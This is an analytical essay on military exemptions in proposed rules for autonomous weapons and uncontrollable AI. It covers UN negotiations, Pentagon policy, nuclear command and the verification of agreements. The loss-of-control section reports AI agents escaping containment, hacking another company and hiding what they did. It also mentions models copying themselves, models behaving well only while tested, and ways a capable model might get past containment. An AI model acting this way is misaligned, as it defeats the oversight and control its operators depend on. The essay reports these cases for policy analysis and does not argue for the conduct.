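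The definition of an autonomous weapon is fairly wide. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told delegates that it depends on what a system can do, whatever its purpose or main function, according to a United Nations transcript. The group considered definitions based on purpose but did not adopt them, so a government can't take a weapon outside the definition by calling it defensive. A weapon does fall outside it if the government's own staff choose a "specific group of targets", such as a particular enemy formation. If they tell the weapon to look for tanks and it decides which tanks to hit, it still counts as autonomous.

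A weapon that meets the definition isn't necessarily illegal, because the two tiers decide that. An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, shows what each tier might contain. (LAWS are lethal autonomous weapons systems, and IHL is international humanitarian law, the laws of war.) The draft's first tier prohibits the use of:

- autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are "inherently indiscriminate" or are "otherwise incapable of being used in compliance with IHL";
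- autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require;
- any autonomous weapon against civilians or civilian objects.

The second tier allows all other autonomous weapons under "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States "should" ensure this by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. They should also prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission, and make sure that someone can deactivate it in time or that it disables itself.

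The first tier bans very little that isn't already illegal. Armies may not attack civilians with any weapon, nor may they use a weapon that can't be used lawfully. The rule about unpredictable effects is the most useful, because it turns a general principle into a test that a commander can apply to a machine. A commander who can't tell what a self-learning drone will attack once it is out of sight isn't allowed to launch it. The draft doesn't contain the phrase "meaningful human control", which the Global Call for AI Red Lines uses.

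The December draft also has a permitted-purpose clause, which would let states keep, acquire or transfer even the unlawful weapons for training and for developing countermeasures, but "only in the minimum quantity necessary". This closely resembles the Mine Ban Treaty's exemption for mines kept for training, which has worked reasonably well without a fixed number. A limit on quantity would work less well here, because an army that kept one copy of a drone's targeting software could install it on thousands of drones.

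By July 2026 the text no longer limited autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, a restriction the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considered important, and it did not ban weapons that target people. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argues that both gaps significantly undermine the text, but still calls it a strong enough basis for negotiations. Further cuts followed in the last week. At a September meeting to prepare for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone, according to the transcript.

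### How the November conference ended

The experts' report went to the CCW's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, after pressure for a treaty had been building. The UN Secretary-General had recommended in 2023 that states conclude a binding ban by 2026, according to UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 164 to 6 to call on the CCW's members to complete the group's text "with a view to future negotiations". The United States, Russia and Israel were among the six against. By September 2026 more than 70 states considered the text a good enough basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

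Halfway through the conference, campaigners counted 98 states in favour of a binding treaty (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). A Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), put the number at around 100 and named the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding measures.

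Russia had said at the September meeting that existing law fully covers these weapons, that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and that the weapons could reduce harm in war. It accepted the need for human control but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes, which would make the rule self-judging.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the last night. A clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. To win over Russia and the United States, the majority gradually weakened it, first to a "framework protocol" and eventually to an "instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. the draft was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions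 and restrictions". By 3.30 a.m. both were gone, leaving a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

Løvold considers this a failure and thinks that states serious about a treaty must now pursue it elsewhere. AFP's report, published in The New Indian Express as *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), was more positive. It described a path towards an agreement but noted that countries with the technology were reluctant. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

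Pessimists about the UN talks have the better case. The instrument could still become a binding protocol, but only if every member of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agrees, and the mandate no longer mentions banning anything. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also called the deal watered down and said it left open whether future measures would be legally binding.

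The experts' text already allowed nearly every weapon the opponents might want, yet they still refused to commit to binding rules, so they weren't seeking an exemption. Weakening the rules apparently doesn't persuade a state that objects to being bound at all. A majority could negotiate a stricter treaty outside the CCW, as governments did for landmines and cluster munitions, but the countries with the most advanced weapons probably wouldn't join.

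### A ship's last few seconds

Many warships carry an automatic gun that shoots down incoming missiles. The American version, Phalanx, has its own radar and can find, track and fire at a target by itself once the crew switches it to automatic.

The military case for letting a ship's Phalanx gun fire on its own is that anti-ship missiles arrive very quickly. A missile flying a few metres above the waves appears over the ship's horizon about 25 kilometres away. At just under the speed of sound, it arrives in roughly 80 seconds, and a supersonic missile may need only 30. Phalanx can hit a missile only in the last kilometre and a half, which the slower one crosses in about five seconds. A sailor can decide beforehand to switch the gun on, but she can't sensibly approve each shot, especially if six missiles arrive together.

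In 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the American frigate *Stark* and killed 37 sailors. Its Phalanx gun was in standby mode. In January 2024 the destroyer *Gravely* used the same type of gun to shoot down a Houthi missile fired from Yemen that had come within about a mile of the ship.

Such systems are also easier to control than newer autonomous weapons. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, gives several reasons. One is that the user is in the same place as the weapon, so he can see when circumstances change and switch it off. Another is that its targets, munitions in the sky, are simple, so he can understand what might make it fire.

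Automatic defences sometimes hit the wrong target. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. The aircrew ejected and survived. In 2003 American Patriot batteries in Iraq mistook a British and an American aircraft for missiles and killed three airmen. A rule that exempts weapons "for intercepting missiles" defines them by their intended target, so it also exempts weapons that can hit crewed aircraft by mistake.

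Existing and proposed rules differ in how they treat the ship's gun. So it helps to compare the gun with a second weapon, a drone that flies over a wood for an hour, looks for enemy soldiers and kills any it finds.

### China's "unacceptable" weapons

In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, China proposed to ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. It gave unacceptable weapons five basic characteristics:

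- they carry enough explosive or other means to kill;
- no person intervenes or exercises control during the entire task;
- nobody can stop them once they have started;
- they kill and maim regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets;
- they learn from their surroundings and develop abilities beyond what people expected.

Most readers take this to mean that a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five characteristics. Only the first clearly applies to the ship's gun. The crew can turn it off, it fires at things that move like missiles, and it doesn't learn. The drone in the wood would probably be acceptable too if an operator could recall it, even though it chooses whom to kill.

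Hardly any real weapon would meet China's definition. An army has little use for a machine that it can't stop and that kills regardless of the target, since its own soldiers would be among the targets. China's ban would therefore restrict armed forces very little. China had already left another gap in 2018, when it said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them.

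China's proposal does put conditions on the second tier. Acceptable weapons must always remain under human control, people must be able to suspend them at any time, and they must comply with the laws of war. If those conditions were binding, they would matter far more than the ban. The fifth characteristic also addresses a danger that the drafters of older arms treaties never had to consider, a weapon that changes after its makers have tested it. Banning such weapons separately would do more good than making this characteristic the last of five conditions for a ban.

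Outsiders would find compliance hard to check because a drone that can be recalled looks the same as one that can't. The difference may be a few lines of software or a radio that its owner has switched off.

### The Pentagon's exemptions and waiver

The United States regulates autonomous weapons through Directive 3000.09, an internal Pentagon policy from 2012, reissued in January 2023. The directive defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

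The directive bans no type of weapon. Instead, it requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon twice, once before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. The 2023 version exempts several kinds of system from this review. The most relevant exemption covers weapons that meet all of these conditions:

- an operator supervises the weapon and can step in to stop it;
- it selects and engages "materiel" targets, meaning equipment and not people;
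- it defends a base with people in it, or a vehicle or vessel with people on board;
- it does so against attacks that leave very little time or that try to overwhelm the defence by numbers.

The ship's gun fits this exemption almost exactly. A similar exemption covers the defence of remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, and another covers non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming a radar.

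The exemption is limited because a weapon that skips the senior review must still pass a legal review and undergo testing. Its conditions are also fairly concrete. An inspector could check whether a gun is mounted on a crewed ship much more easily than whether an official intended to use it defensively.

The drone in the wood hunts people and defends nothing nearby, so three senior officials would still have to approve it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", but not the legal review. Urgent need is likely to arise in a war, when an army would most want the drone. The defense department itself decides whether the need is urgent, so from other countries' perspective the waiver is self-judging.

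American law gives Congress some oversight, partly by requiring the Pentagon to report changes to the directive. Foreign governments get no such reports. The Pentagon can also rewrite the policy, which was one of Anthropic's worries in its dispute over military use of Claude. The directive may well prevent accidents, but it gives a rival no reason to limit its own weapons.

### Sparing interceptors or sparing people

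A treaty could exempt missile interceptors by name. The December draft left this possible by reserving the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems" from the definition. The September definition includes interceptors that are capable of killing, such as the ship's gun that shot down an American aircraft in 1996. These interceptors would have to meet the second tier's conditions, which a gun on a crewed ship could do without much trouble.

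Türkiye wanted more certainty, so before the experts adopted their report, it put on record that it understood the rule on human control to permit autonomous functions within limits a person had authorised earlier, "including for self-protection and navigation". It added that human control need not be direct and constant. This reading is sensible for a ship's gun that the crew has switched on. But it would also cover a drone whose mission an officer authorised before take-off, so a reading meant to protect ships could permit most autonomous weapons.

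The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit developing or using any autonomous weapon that is triggered by a person's presence or has people as its target profile. It would limit all other autonomous weapons to attacking "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships.

The words "by nature" cover objects such as tanks but exclude those that are military only temporarily. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus used to carry soldiers. It may be a lawful target during that journey, but it could be carrying schoolchildren again by the time a weapon strikes.

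Under the ICRC's rule, a ship may shoot down missiles automatically, but a drone may not hunt soldiers in a wood on its own. A machine would struggle to recognise when a soldier is wounded or trying to surrender, and attacking him then would be a war crime. The ICRC also fears that police forces, criminals and terrorists would get hold of weapons that hunt people. The treaty would reduce that risk by stopping states from building such weapons at all.

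The ICRC's proposed rule would still allow some autonomous weapons that kill people. An autonomous missile could sink a warship with 200 sailors on board, for example, because its target is the ship. Armed forces that mainly want to destroy tanks, ships and air defences would therefore lose relatively little.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of 270 organisations, wants to ban weapons that target people and weapons that inherently operate without meaningful human control. Human Rights Watch, which helped found the coalition, says all other autonomous weapons could operate only with such control. The ship's gun could probably pass this test, but that depends largely on whether switching it on and watching it counts as meaningful control.

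Armies have serious objections to a ban on using autonomous weapons to target people. Soldiers on foot are lawful targets and do much of the fighting. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between drones and their operators. A jammed drone often crashes unless it can finish the attack by itself, which makes autonomous drones very attractive.

The line between people and objects can also be awkward to draw. The US Navy upgraded Phalanx so that it could fire at small boats and helicopters as well as missiles. A speedboat packed with explosives may be nearly as urgent a threat as a missile, and it could arguably qualify for the Pentagon's exemption because it is equipment. But a speedboat is not military by nature, so the ICRC's rule would require a person to decide whether to fire. This seems right in a busy strait, where most speedboats carry fishermen or tourists, and boats are slow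 enough to give that person some time to think.

An exemption for interceptors would do little to weaken a ban. They act only when something flies at them, they stay close to the people they protect, and navies have used them for decades. An exemption for all "defensive" weapons would be much broader, because the term could cover almost anything, including a drone that attacks enemy soldiers before they can attack.

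### Declarations that bind nobody

Governments have also written non-binding rules for military AI more broadly. The United States launched a political declaration on responsible military use in February 2023, and more than 50 governments eventually endorsed it. It calls for legal reviews, testing, training and the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. China, Russia and India did not join.

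The first version of the declaration asked states to keep humans in control of all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. Although the declaration is not legally binding, the United States dropped that sentence, the clearest limit in the text, before opening the declaration for endorsement by other states in November 2023.

A separate series of summits, called REAIM, began in The Hague in February 2023. China and the United States joined its first call to action. The hosts did not invite Russia. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a "blueprint" that included human control over nuclear weapons, but China declined to. At the third, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document, and neither the United States nor China signed.

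The declarations impose no obligations, so they contain no defence exemptions. Even so, support for them from the biggest military powers shrank. The declarations may still help officers who want to buy safer systems, because they describe good practice in some detail.

### Human control of nuclear launch

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement has no exemption for emergencies, retaliation or national defence. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise in 2022. In December 2024, Congress made it American policy that AI must not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders.

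The need for speed justifies automating a ship's gun, but it is a much weaker reason to automate a nuclear launch. A country with missile submarines can survive a first strike and retaliate hours or days later, so it doesn't need a machine to respond within seconds. A leader who delegates the launch decision to a machine also gives up the most important power of the office.

In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system to pass on nuclear launch orders if an attack had killed the leadership. By most accounts, its designers considered making it fully automatic but left the last decision to a few officers in a bunker. Russia reportedly still maintains it.

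The Lima statement is strict but covers only the decision itself. An AI system could read satellite data, report that missiles will land in 15 minutes and recommend a response. If the president approved it, a human would have made the decision, so nobody would have crossed the line. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly dismissed a computer warning of five American missiles as a false alarm. An officer whose AI system had been right for ten years might find it harder to dismiss such a warning. The Global Call's version of the red line also forbids handing "critical command-and-control decisions" to AI, which might cover some of the steps before the final decision.

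Nuclear powers have been less willing to accept the principle from others. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it. Washington had already promised not to let machines launch missiles, so it probably objected because it prefers to set the limit itself, without the General Assembly supervising it.

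Nobody can currently verify the promise, because the Lima statement provides for no inspections and launch procedures are among nuclear powers' most closely guarded secrets. Even an inspector with full access to the software could not tell how carefully a president would consider its recommendation before accepting it.

Verification may matter less for this red line than for most others, because cheating would bring little benefit. A government that secretly gave a machine the power to launch nuclear weapons would risk an accidental war without deterring its rivals any better, since they wouldn't know the machine existed.

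## Should an exemption cover AI that could escape human control?

An exemption probably shouldn't cover AI that could do catastrophic damage after escaping human control. Defence exemptions usually allow dangerous things that serve a good purpose, so a laboratory may hold nerve agent to make an antidote. A good purpose is a much weaker justification for AI that could escape its operators, because it would then do things nobody intended. Some governments will want an exemption anyway, mostly because they fear that a rival won't stop developing such AI.

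### The argument from intent

The loss-of-control red lines would ban AI that copies or improves itself without authorisation, and AI that people cannot shut down. The case against exempting armed forces from them runs roughly as follows:

1. An exemption for protective work is reasonable when harm depends mainly on what the owner intends.
2. AI that escapes control can do harm whatever its owner intended.
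3. That harm reaches the owner as well as everyone else.
4. No government can yet make escape unlikely enough to be acceptable.
5. A defence purpose is therefore no reason to exempt a programme that builds such AI, and a government that understands the danger shouldn't want the exemption.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes the point about owners bluntly in the subtitle of *Control Inversion*, which is advertised on the website that hosts his *Chapter 8* (2025), part of an essay against building AI that could replace people. According to the subtitle, superintelligent agents (AI far more capable than people) "would absorb power, not grant it". A general who built one to defeat his enemies wouldn't be able to command it either.

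### How well does it hold up?

Older weapons could also cause harm that nobody intended. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, died of smallpox that came from a laboratory in her building. The scientists there meant no harm, and nobody established how the virus reached her. So AI that escapes is less novel than the argument implies, because contagious germs also endanger the people who keep them.

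But governments restrict smallpox more tightly than other germs. Only two laboratories, one in Atlanta and one in Siberia, may keep the live virus. The World Health Organization inspects both and oversees their research. Governments still kept an exemption for something that spreads by itself, but a far smaller one than the Biological Weapons Convention allows.

There is already decent evidence that AI can escape the control of well-intentioned people. More than a thousand OpenAI agents broke out of containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The agents tried to hide what they were doing and acknowledged to one another that it went against their instructions.

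A military purpose may make escape more likely. A cyber unit wants agents that hide from defenders, survive attempts to remove them and keep working when they lose contact with their base. An agent with those abilities would be very hard to recall if it went wrong.

The claim that losing control of an AI also harms its owner is weaker for today's systems. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI stayed in business. A government might therefore tolerate a risk that falls mostly on foreigners. That would be a serious mistake with superintelligent AI, because the owner can shut the system down and would be the first obstacle to any system that acted to keep itself running.

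It is harder to judge whether precautions could work. Experts at a London discussion summarised by The Future Society considered denying advanced models access to the hardware they run on, and to large financial and cloud-computing services. They also recognised that this could fail, because a capable model might find a backdoor or persuade people to do what it couldn't do itself. An army can keep a model in a guarded building with no internet connection, which is better security than most companies manage. Yet the Stuxnet worm got into an Iranian plant that was also offline, even though it couldn't persuade people to help it, as a capable model might.

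The argument is therefore strong for superintelligent AI, at least until someone finds a reliable way to control it. It is only moderately strong for ordinary agents that copy themselves, because defenders may be able to find and delete them.

### Why governments may want one anyway

Some governments may not believe in the danger, and even supporters of a ban describe the danger differently. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create Department* that one OpenAI researcher thinks superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong", while a Google DeepMind engineer considers catastrophe the most likely outcome. A sceptical official can reasonably point out that every known escape has been small.

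Doubt that AI could escape human control is a poor reason to insist on an exemption, however. If AI will never be powerful enough to escape, it probably won't be powerful enough to give one country lasting dominance, so a government loses little by giving up the exemption. The exemption is valuable only to a government that expects AI to become enormously powerful and stay under human control. Both could happen, but relying on that is a big risk.

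The hope of a decisive advantage is a more serious objection. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to develop AI as capable as people. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He may have meant AI in general. *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) explains that he had said he would use the word for all AI because "artificial" makes it sound fake, and that the federal government has since adopted "super intelligence" as its general term.

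A little algebra shows when it makes sense for a country to build superintelligent AI first. Suppose that a country that builds it loses control of it with probability *q*. Success brings that country a benefit of *G*, a loss of control does *L* of harm to every country, and a rival's success does *D* of harm to a country. Assume that only the first system matters.

If the rival has stopped, building is worthwhile only when (1 − *q*)*G* is greater than *qL*, where *q* is the chance of losing control, *G* is the gain from success and *L* is the loss from disaster. If disaster is nine times as bad as success is good, the chance of losing control has to be below 10%, so a cautious government would stop too.

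Now suppose the rival will certainly build it, with the same chance of disaster. Staying out is worth −(1 − *q*)*D* − *qL*, and building it first is worth (1 − *q*)*G* − *qL*. The disaster term, −*qL*, cancels out, so building it first looks better even if *q* is 90%.

This algebra is too simple, because a second project adds its own chance of escape and a race makes both sides careless. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that can skimp on safety to finish sooner, and finds that adding teams can increase the danger. But the algebra shows that a government can take the danger entirely seriously and still race if it is sure its rival won't stop.

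Under a defence exemption, each government would know that the other's military programme could lawfully continue, so each would have a reason to continue its own.

American strategists may prefer not to choose yet. In his newsletter *Import AI 473*, Clark (2026) summarised a paper by the think tank RAND that recommends a "Freedom of Action" strategy. Under this strategy, the United States would try to secure a geopolitical advantage and ensure humanity's survival, while keeping its options open because so much is uncertain. A treaty without exemptions would close one of those options. But RAND also wants the country to build technology for verifying possible agreements, so the strategy doesn't rule out a ban.

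Armed forces also legitimately want to study threats they may have to face. A June 2026 amendment text from the House Rules Committee (2026) provides for war games on how advanced AI might create national-security crises, threaten the military's plans or "create strategic opportunities" for the United States. It also lists "model autonomy" and "strategic deception" among the capabilities of concern. War games don't require building a dangerous system, but the phrase about opportunities suggests an interest beyond defence.

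Laboratories can also test models that already exist. In 2024 Xudong Pan, Jiarun Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai gave two openly available models tools for operating a computer and told them to copy themselves. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* reported that one model succeeded in half the trials and the other in 90%. This work was useful, but a ban on any model "capable of" replicating might make it illegal. It would be sensible to let military laboratories run similar tests.

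Such permission needn't extend to building superintelligent AI to learn how to fight it. A chemist can test an antidote against a tiny amount of nerve agent, but there may be no amount of superintelligence small enough to be safe. Defence scientists could rightly reply that weaker models are a poor guide to stronger ones, which may recognise a test and behave well until it is over. But that is also a reason to doubt that the scientists could contain a stronger model while studying it.

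### A general's signature

A government might argue that its programme already complies and so needs no exemption. The ban on self-replicating AI that the Global Call for AI Red Lines proposes applies only "without explicit human authorization", which could mean two things. The phrase could refer to what the AI does, in which case a system that can copy itself unprompted is illegal even if a general approved the project. It could also refer to how people develop the AI, in which case the general's approval makes the system legal. Drafters should specify which meaning they intend, because a defence ministry will choose the second.

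Even honest authorisation may mean little if AI systems design their own successors. Suppose the general approves a model that designs its successor, which then designs another. By the tenth generation, he has authorised a system that no person designed and perhaps no one understands. Participants in London thought AI was already helping to improve AI, which would make any threshold contentious. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI for what tomorrow’s AI* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company used AI in its research. People still run that research, so a military programme that worked the same way could truthfully claim to have human approval.

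Other wording leaves less room for authorised exceptions. The experts in London discussed an outright ban on models that update their own weights autonomously in real time, which would apply even if someone had approved the model. The Global Call's red line on AI that people cannot terminate doesn't mention authorisation either. A general can authorise a system to copy itself, but if his staff can't shut it down, his approval doesn't change that.

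### One programme can be enough

A ban on AI help with nerve agents can still work if several laboratories are exempt, because it stops most amateurs and terrorists from getting that help. Even a thief who copied an exempt model would need someone able to make the nerve agent, and an attack would probably be limited to one place.

AI that escapes human control could cause harm without anyone stealing or misusing it. If it is powerful enough, the first escape could harm every country, including those that obeyed the ban. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer called this kind of problem "weakest-link". His example was an island where each family builds part of a sea wall, and everyone is flooded if any part is too low.

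The risk also grows with time and with the number of exempt programmes. If one programme has a 1% chance of a catastrophic escape each year, the chance over ten years is about 10%. With ten such programmes it is about 63%, assuming that their failures are independent. Even a government that fully trusted its own programme would have to worry about the other nine. Nobody knows the real annual figure, which may be far higher or lower than 1%.

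A ban on superintelligence could fail completely even if 99 per cent of the world's AI laboratories obeyed it. The share of conduct that is exempt is therefore a less useful guide to how well a ban works here than it is for chemical weapons.

### Military projects in two proposed bans

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. A second definition covers AI able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". Under the bill, no "person or entity" could develop or deploy either kind, and individuals who break the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

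The summary doesn't mention military projects. Defence contractors would be covered, since a company is an entity, but it is less clear that a government laboratory would be. According to Reason, the bill's central ban applies to any "person" who develops, possesses, funds or deploys a prohibited system. American courts normally presume that "person" in a statute does not include the federal government unless Congress indicates otherwise, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019). If Congress wants the ban to bind the Pentagon, naming the Pentagon in the bill would be safer.

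The sponsors describe the bill's prison terms as similar to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. This isn't reassuring, because the US government makes nuclear weapons while barring private citizens from doing so. The announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Temporarily Pause*, presented the bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that people cannot control. The sponsors may well want to stop the military too, but companies are clearly their main target.

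The bill would also restrict research. It would prohibit any system with one of six "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to automate AI research, deceive people or modify its own functions. Because the ban covers possession and internal use, a laboratory could breach it by keeping such a system only to study it. The summary mentions no research exemption, although a new federal department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

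The bill's sponsors say today's models can already automate AI research and hack into computers. If they are right, the ban would take away models that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies use now, and both would fight for an exemption. A ban on superintelligence alone would affect them much less. Cappelletti reported that the full bill is unlikely to pass Congress. Casar now wants a "skinny bill" on AI that builds better AI, and thinks some Republicans might support it. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that British lawmakers also have a bill against superintelligence.

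The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California organisation that has long warned about superintelligent AI, is much clearer about governments. Article I binds the state itself, so a military project to build superintelligence would break the treaty just as a commercial one would. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, a limit that leading commercial models had already passed by 2024. Armies could keep using AI deemed safe under the treaty.

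The institute's draft would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify, even if a defence laboratory called the work protective. This follows from the argument from intent. Governments would have to give up a lot, since a cheaper way to train models might help hospitals as much as armies. The ban covers only premature superintelligence, so it could end once people know how to build such AI safely.

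### Sabotage instead of a ban

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes an alternative called mutual assured AI malfunction. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI company Scale AI. If one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and in the worst case by bombing data centres. Each state holds back because it expects this response. The paper argues that the AI superpowers are already in this position, because such projects are fairly easy to disrupt.

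Deterrence does not exempt military projects, and a secret military bid for superintelligence is the obvious target. But it doesn't ban all military AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want the United States to use more AI in its armed forces, and expect rivals to tolerate ordinary military systems. Research isn't exempt either. A project in which AI rapidly improves AI could provoke an attack whatever its purpose, because rivals would be in danger whether it succeeded or its owner lost control.

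Deterrence is attractive because it doesn't require a signed agreement, and a state that doubts the danger of escape may still fear a cyberattack on its data centres. It also addresses the fear that a rival will go first, and an exemption does the most harm by increasing that fear.

However, a state can only deter a project it knows about. Exempt military programmes would be among the best hidden, and bombing one data centre may not destroy copies of the model elsewhere. The threshold for a strike is also vague, because a large training run for a harmless model may look like a bid for dominance. A mistaken strike on a nuclear-armed country could start a war. A strike could also come too late if the AI had already escaped.

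The threat would probably work better alongside a treaty without exemptions, since any large secret project would then be a breach. The institute's draft treaty also allows states to take "protective actions" against a country that tries to build superintelligence. If the treaty exempted defence, a government that discovered such a project would first have to decide whether the exemption covered it.

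### What Washington and Beijing have said in 2026

In 2026, American and Chinese leaders have discussed limits on AI, mostly in general terms. According to the Global Call for AI Red Lines, Trump and Xi Jinping discussed the need for "guardrails" at their summit. The campaign cites no shared rule from those talks on self-replicating AI or AI that people cannot shut down. Participants in London had thought any universal red line on loss of control would first require coordination between the two countries.

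The Global Call also counts the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, and the US vice president, JD Vance, among supporters of binding international guardrails. That seems optimistic in Vance's case, given Trump's rejection of international control. In his September speech to the United Nations, Trump also boasted that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would keep it that way. He could still make a deal with China alone, but he may not want to stop a race he thinks the United States is winning.

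During Xi's state visit to Washington that week, Sanders urged Trump to work with Xi on limits that included a ban on superintelligence. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", Roll Call reported. Inspections could begin while both countries kept their military programmes, but a ban on superintelligence would achieve little unless it covered those programmes too.

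## How could an exemption be limited so that the ban survives?

The main way to limit an exemption is to make exempt work easy to tell apart from forbidden work. If a government declares its exempt laboratories and lets outsiders check them, inspectors can treat the same activity anywhere else as suspicious. Defence laboratories will resist this because they have secrets to protect. AI also makes checking harder, because a computer designing an antidote looks much like one designing a poison. Drafting the exemption well can reduce both problems but can't remove them.

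### Why governments refuse inspectors

Rivals could save a lot of money by agreeing not to build the same weapons, yet they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the usual explanation, fear of cheating, is incomplete. A state can prove its honesty by letting inspectors in, but doing so can also expose its military weaknesses. A team that confirms a base has no banned missiles may also find out how best to attack it. An agreement therefore has to reveal enough to expose cheating without giving the inspecting side a military advantage, and sometimes no level of inspection does both.

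After the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so because it feared the United States would use what inspectors saw to help overthrow it, not because it was hiding weapons. The obstruction left other governments unsure whether Iraq had given up its weapons programmes, and that doubt contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because they might reveal how weak its forces were. The most successful arms agreement of that period limited battleships and other large warships, which spies could monitor without inspections.

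Coe and Vaynman also work out when an agreement can survive without inspectors. In a slightly simplified form, a state that is tempted to arm in secret will comply if

(*p* + *t*(1 − *p*)) × *S* ≥ *pG* − *k*

Here *p* is the chance that a round of secret work produces the weapon, and *t* is the chance that the other side notices work that hasn't yet succeeded. *S* is the reward for complying, which the state loses if the other side finds out. *G* is how much better off the state would be with the weapon than under punishment, and *k* is the cost of the work. Suppose *p* is 10%, *S* is 10, *G* is 60 and *k* is 1. The other side must then have at least a 44% chance of noticing work that hasn't yet succeeded.

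A defence exemption makes this harder in two ways. It lowers *t*, because a spy who discovers the work can't tell whether it is lawful. It also lowers *k*, because the exempt programme has already paid for the staff and equipment. If *k* falls to zero, the other side has to notice 56% of attempts, even though the exemption has made them harder to notice.

Governments' willingness to accept inspectors can change. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, sometimes opens the way to arms control. Rivals that expect deception may then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive checks.

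### When lawful and forbidden work look alike

A technology is easier to inspect if outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and if it is rare enough that inspectors see little besides the technology itself.

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a ballistic missile freeze, largely because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets still took off from open pads. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

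Civilian and military nuclear plants are harder to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs. But nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so inspectors who visit one learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Most governments have accepted those inspections.

Anti-satellite weapons had neither advantage. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and by the 1980s so many military and commercial activities relied on satellites that American officials feared what Soviet inspectors would discover. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

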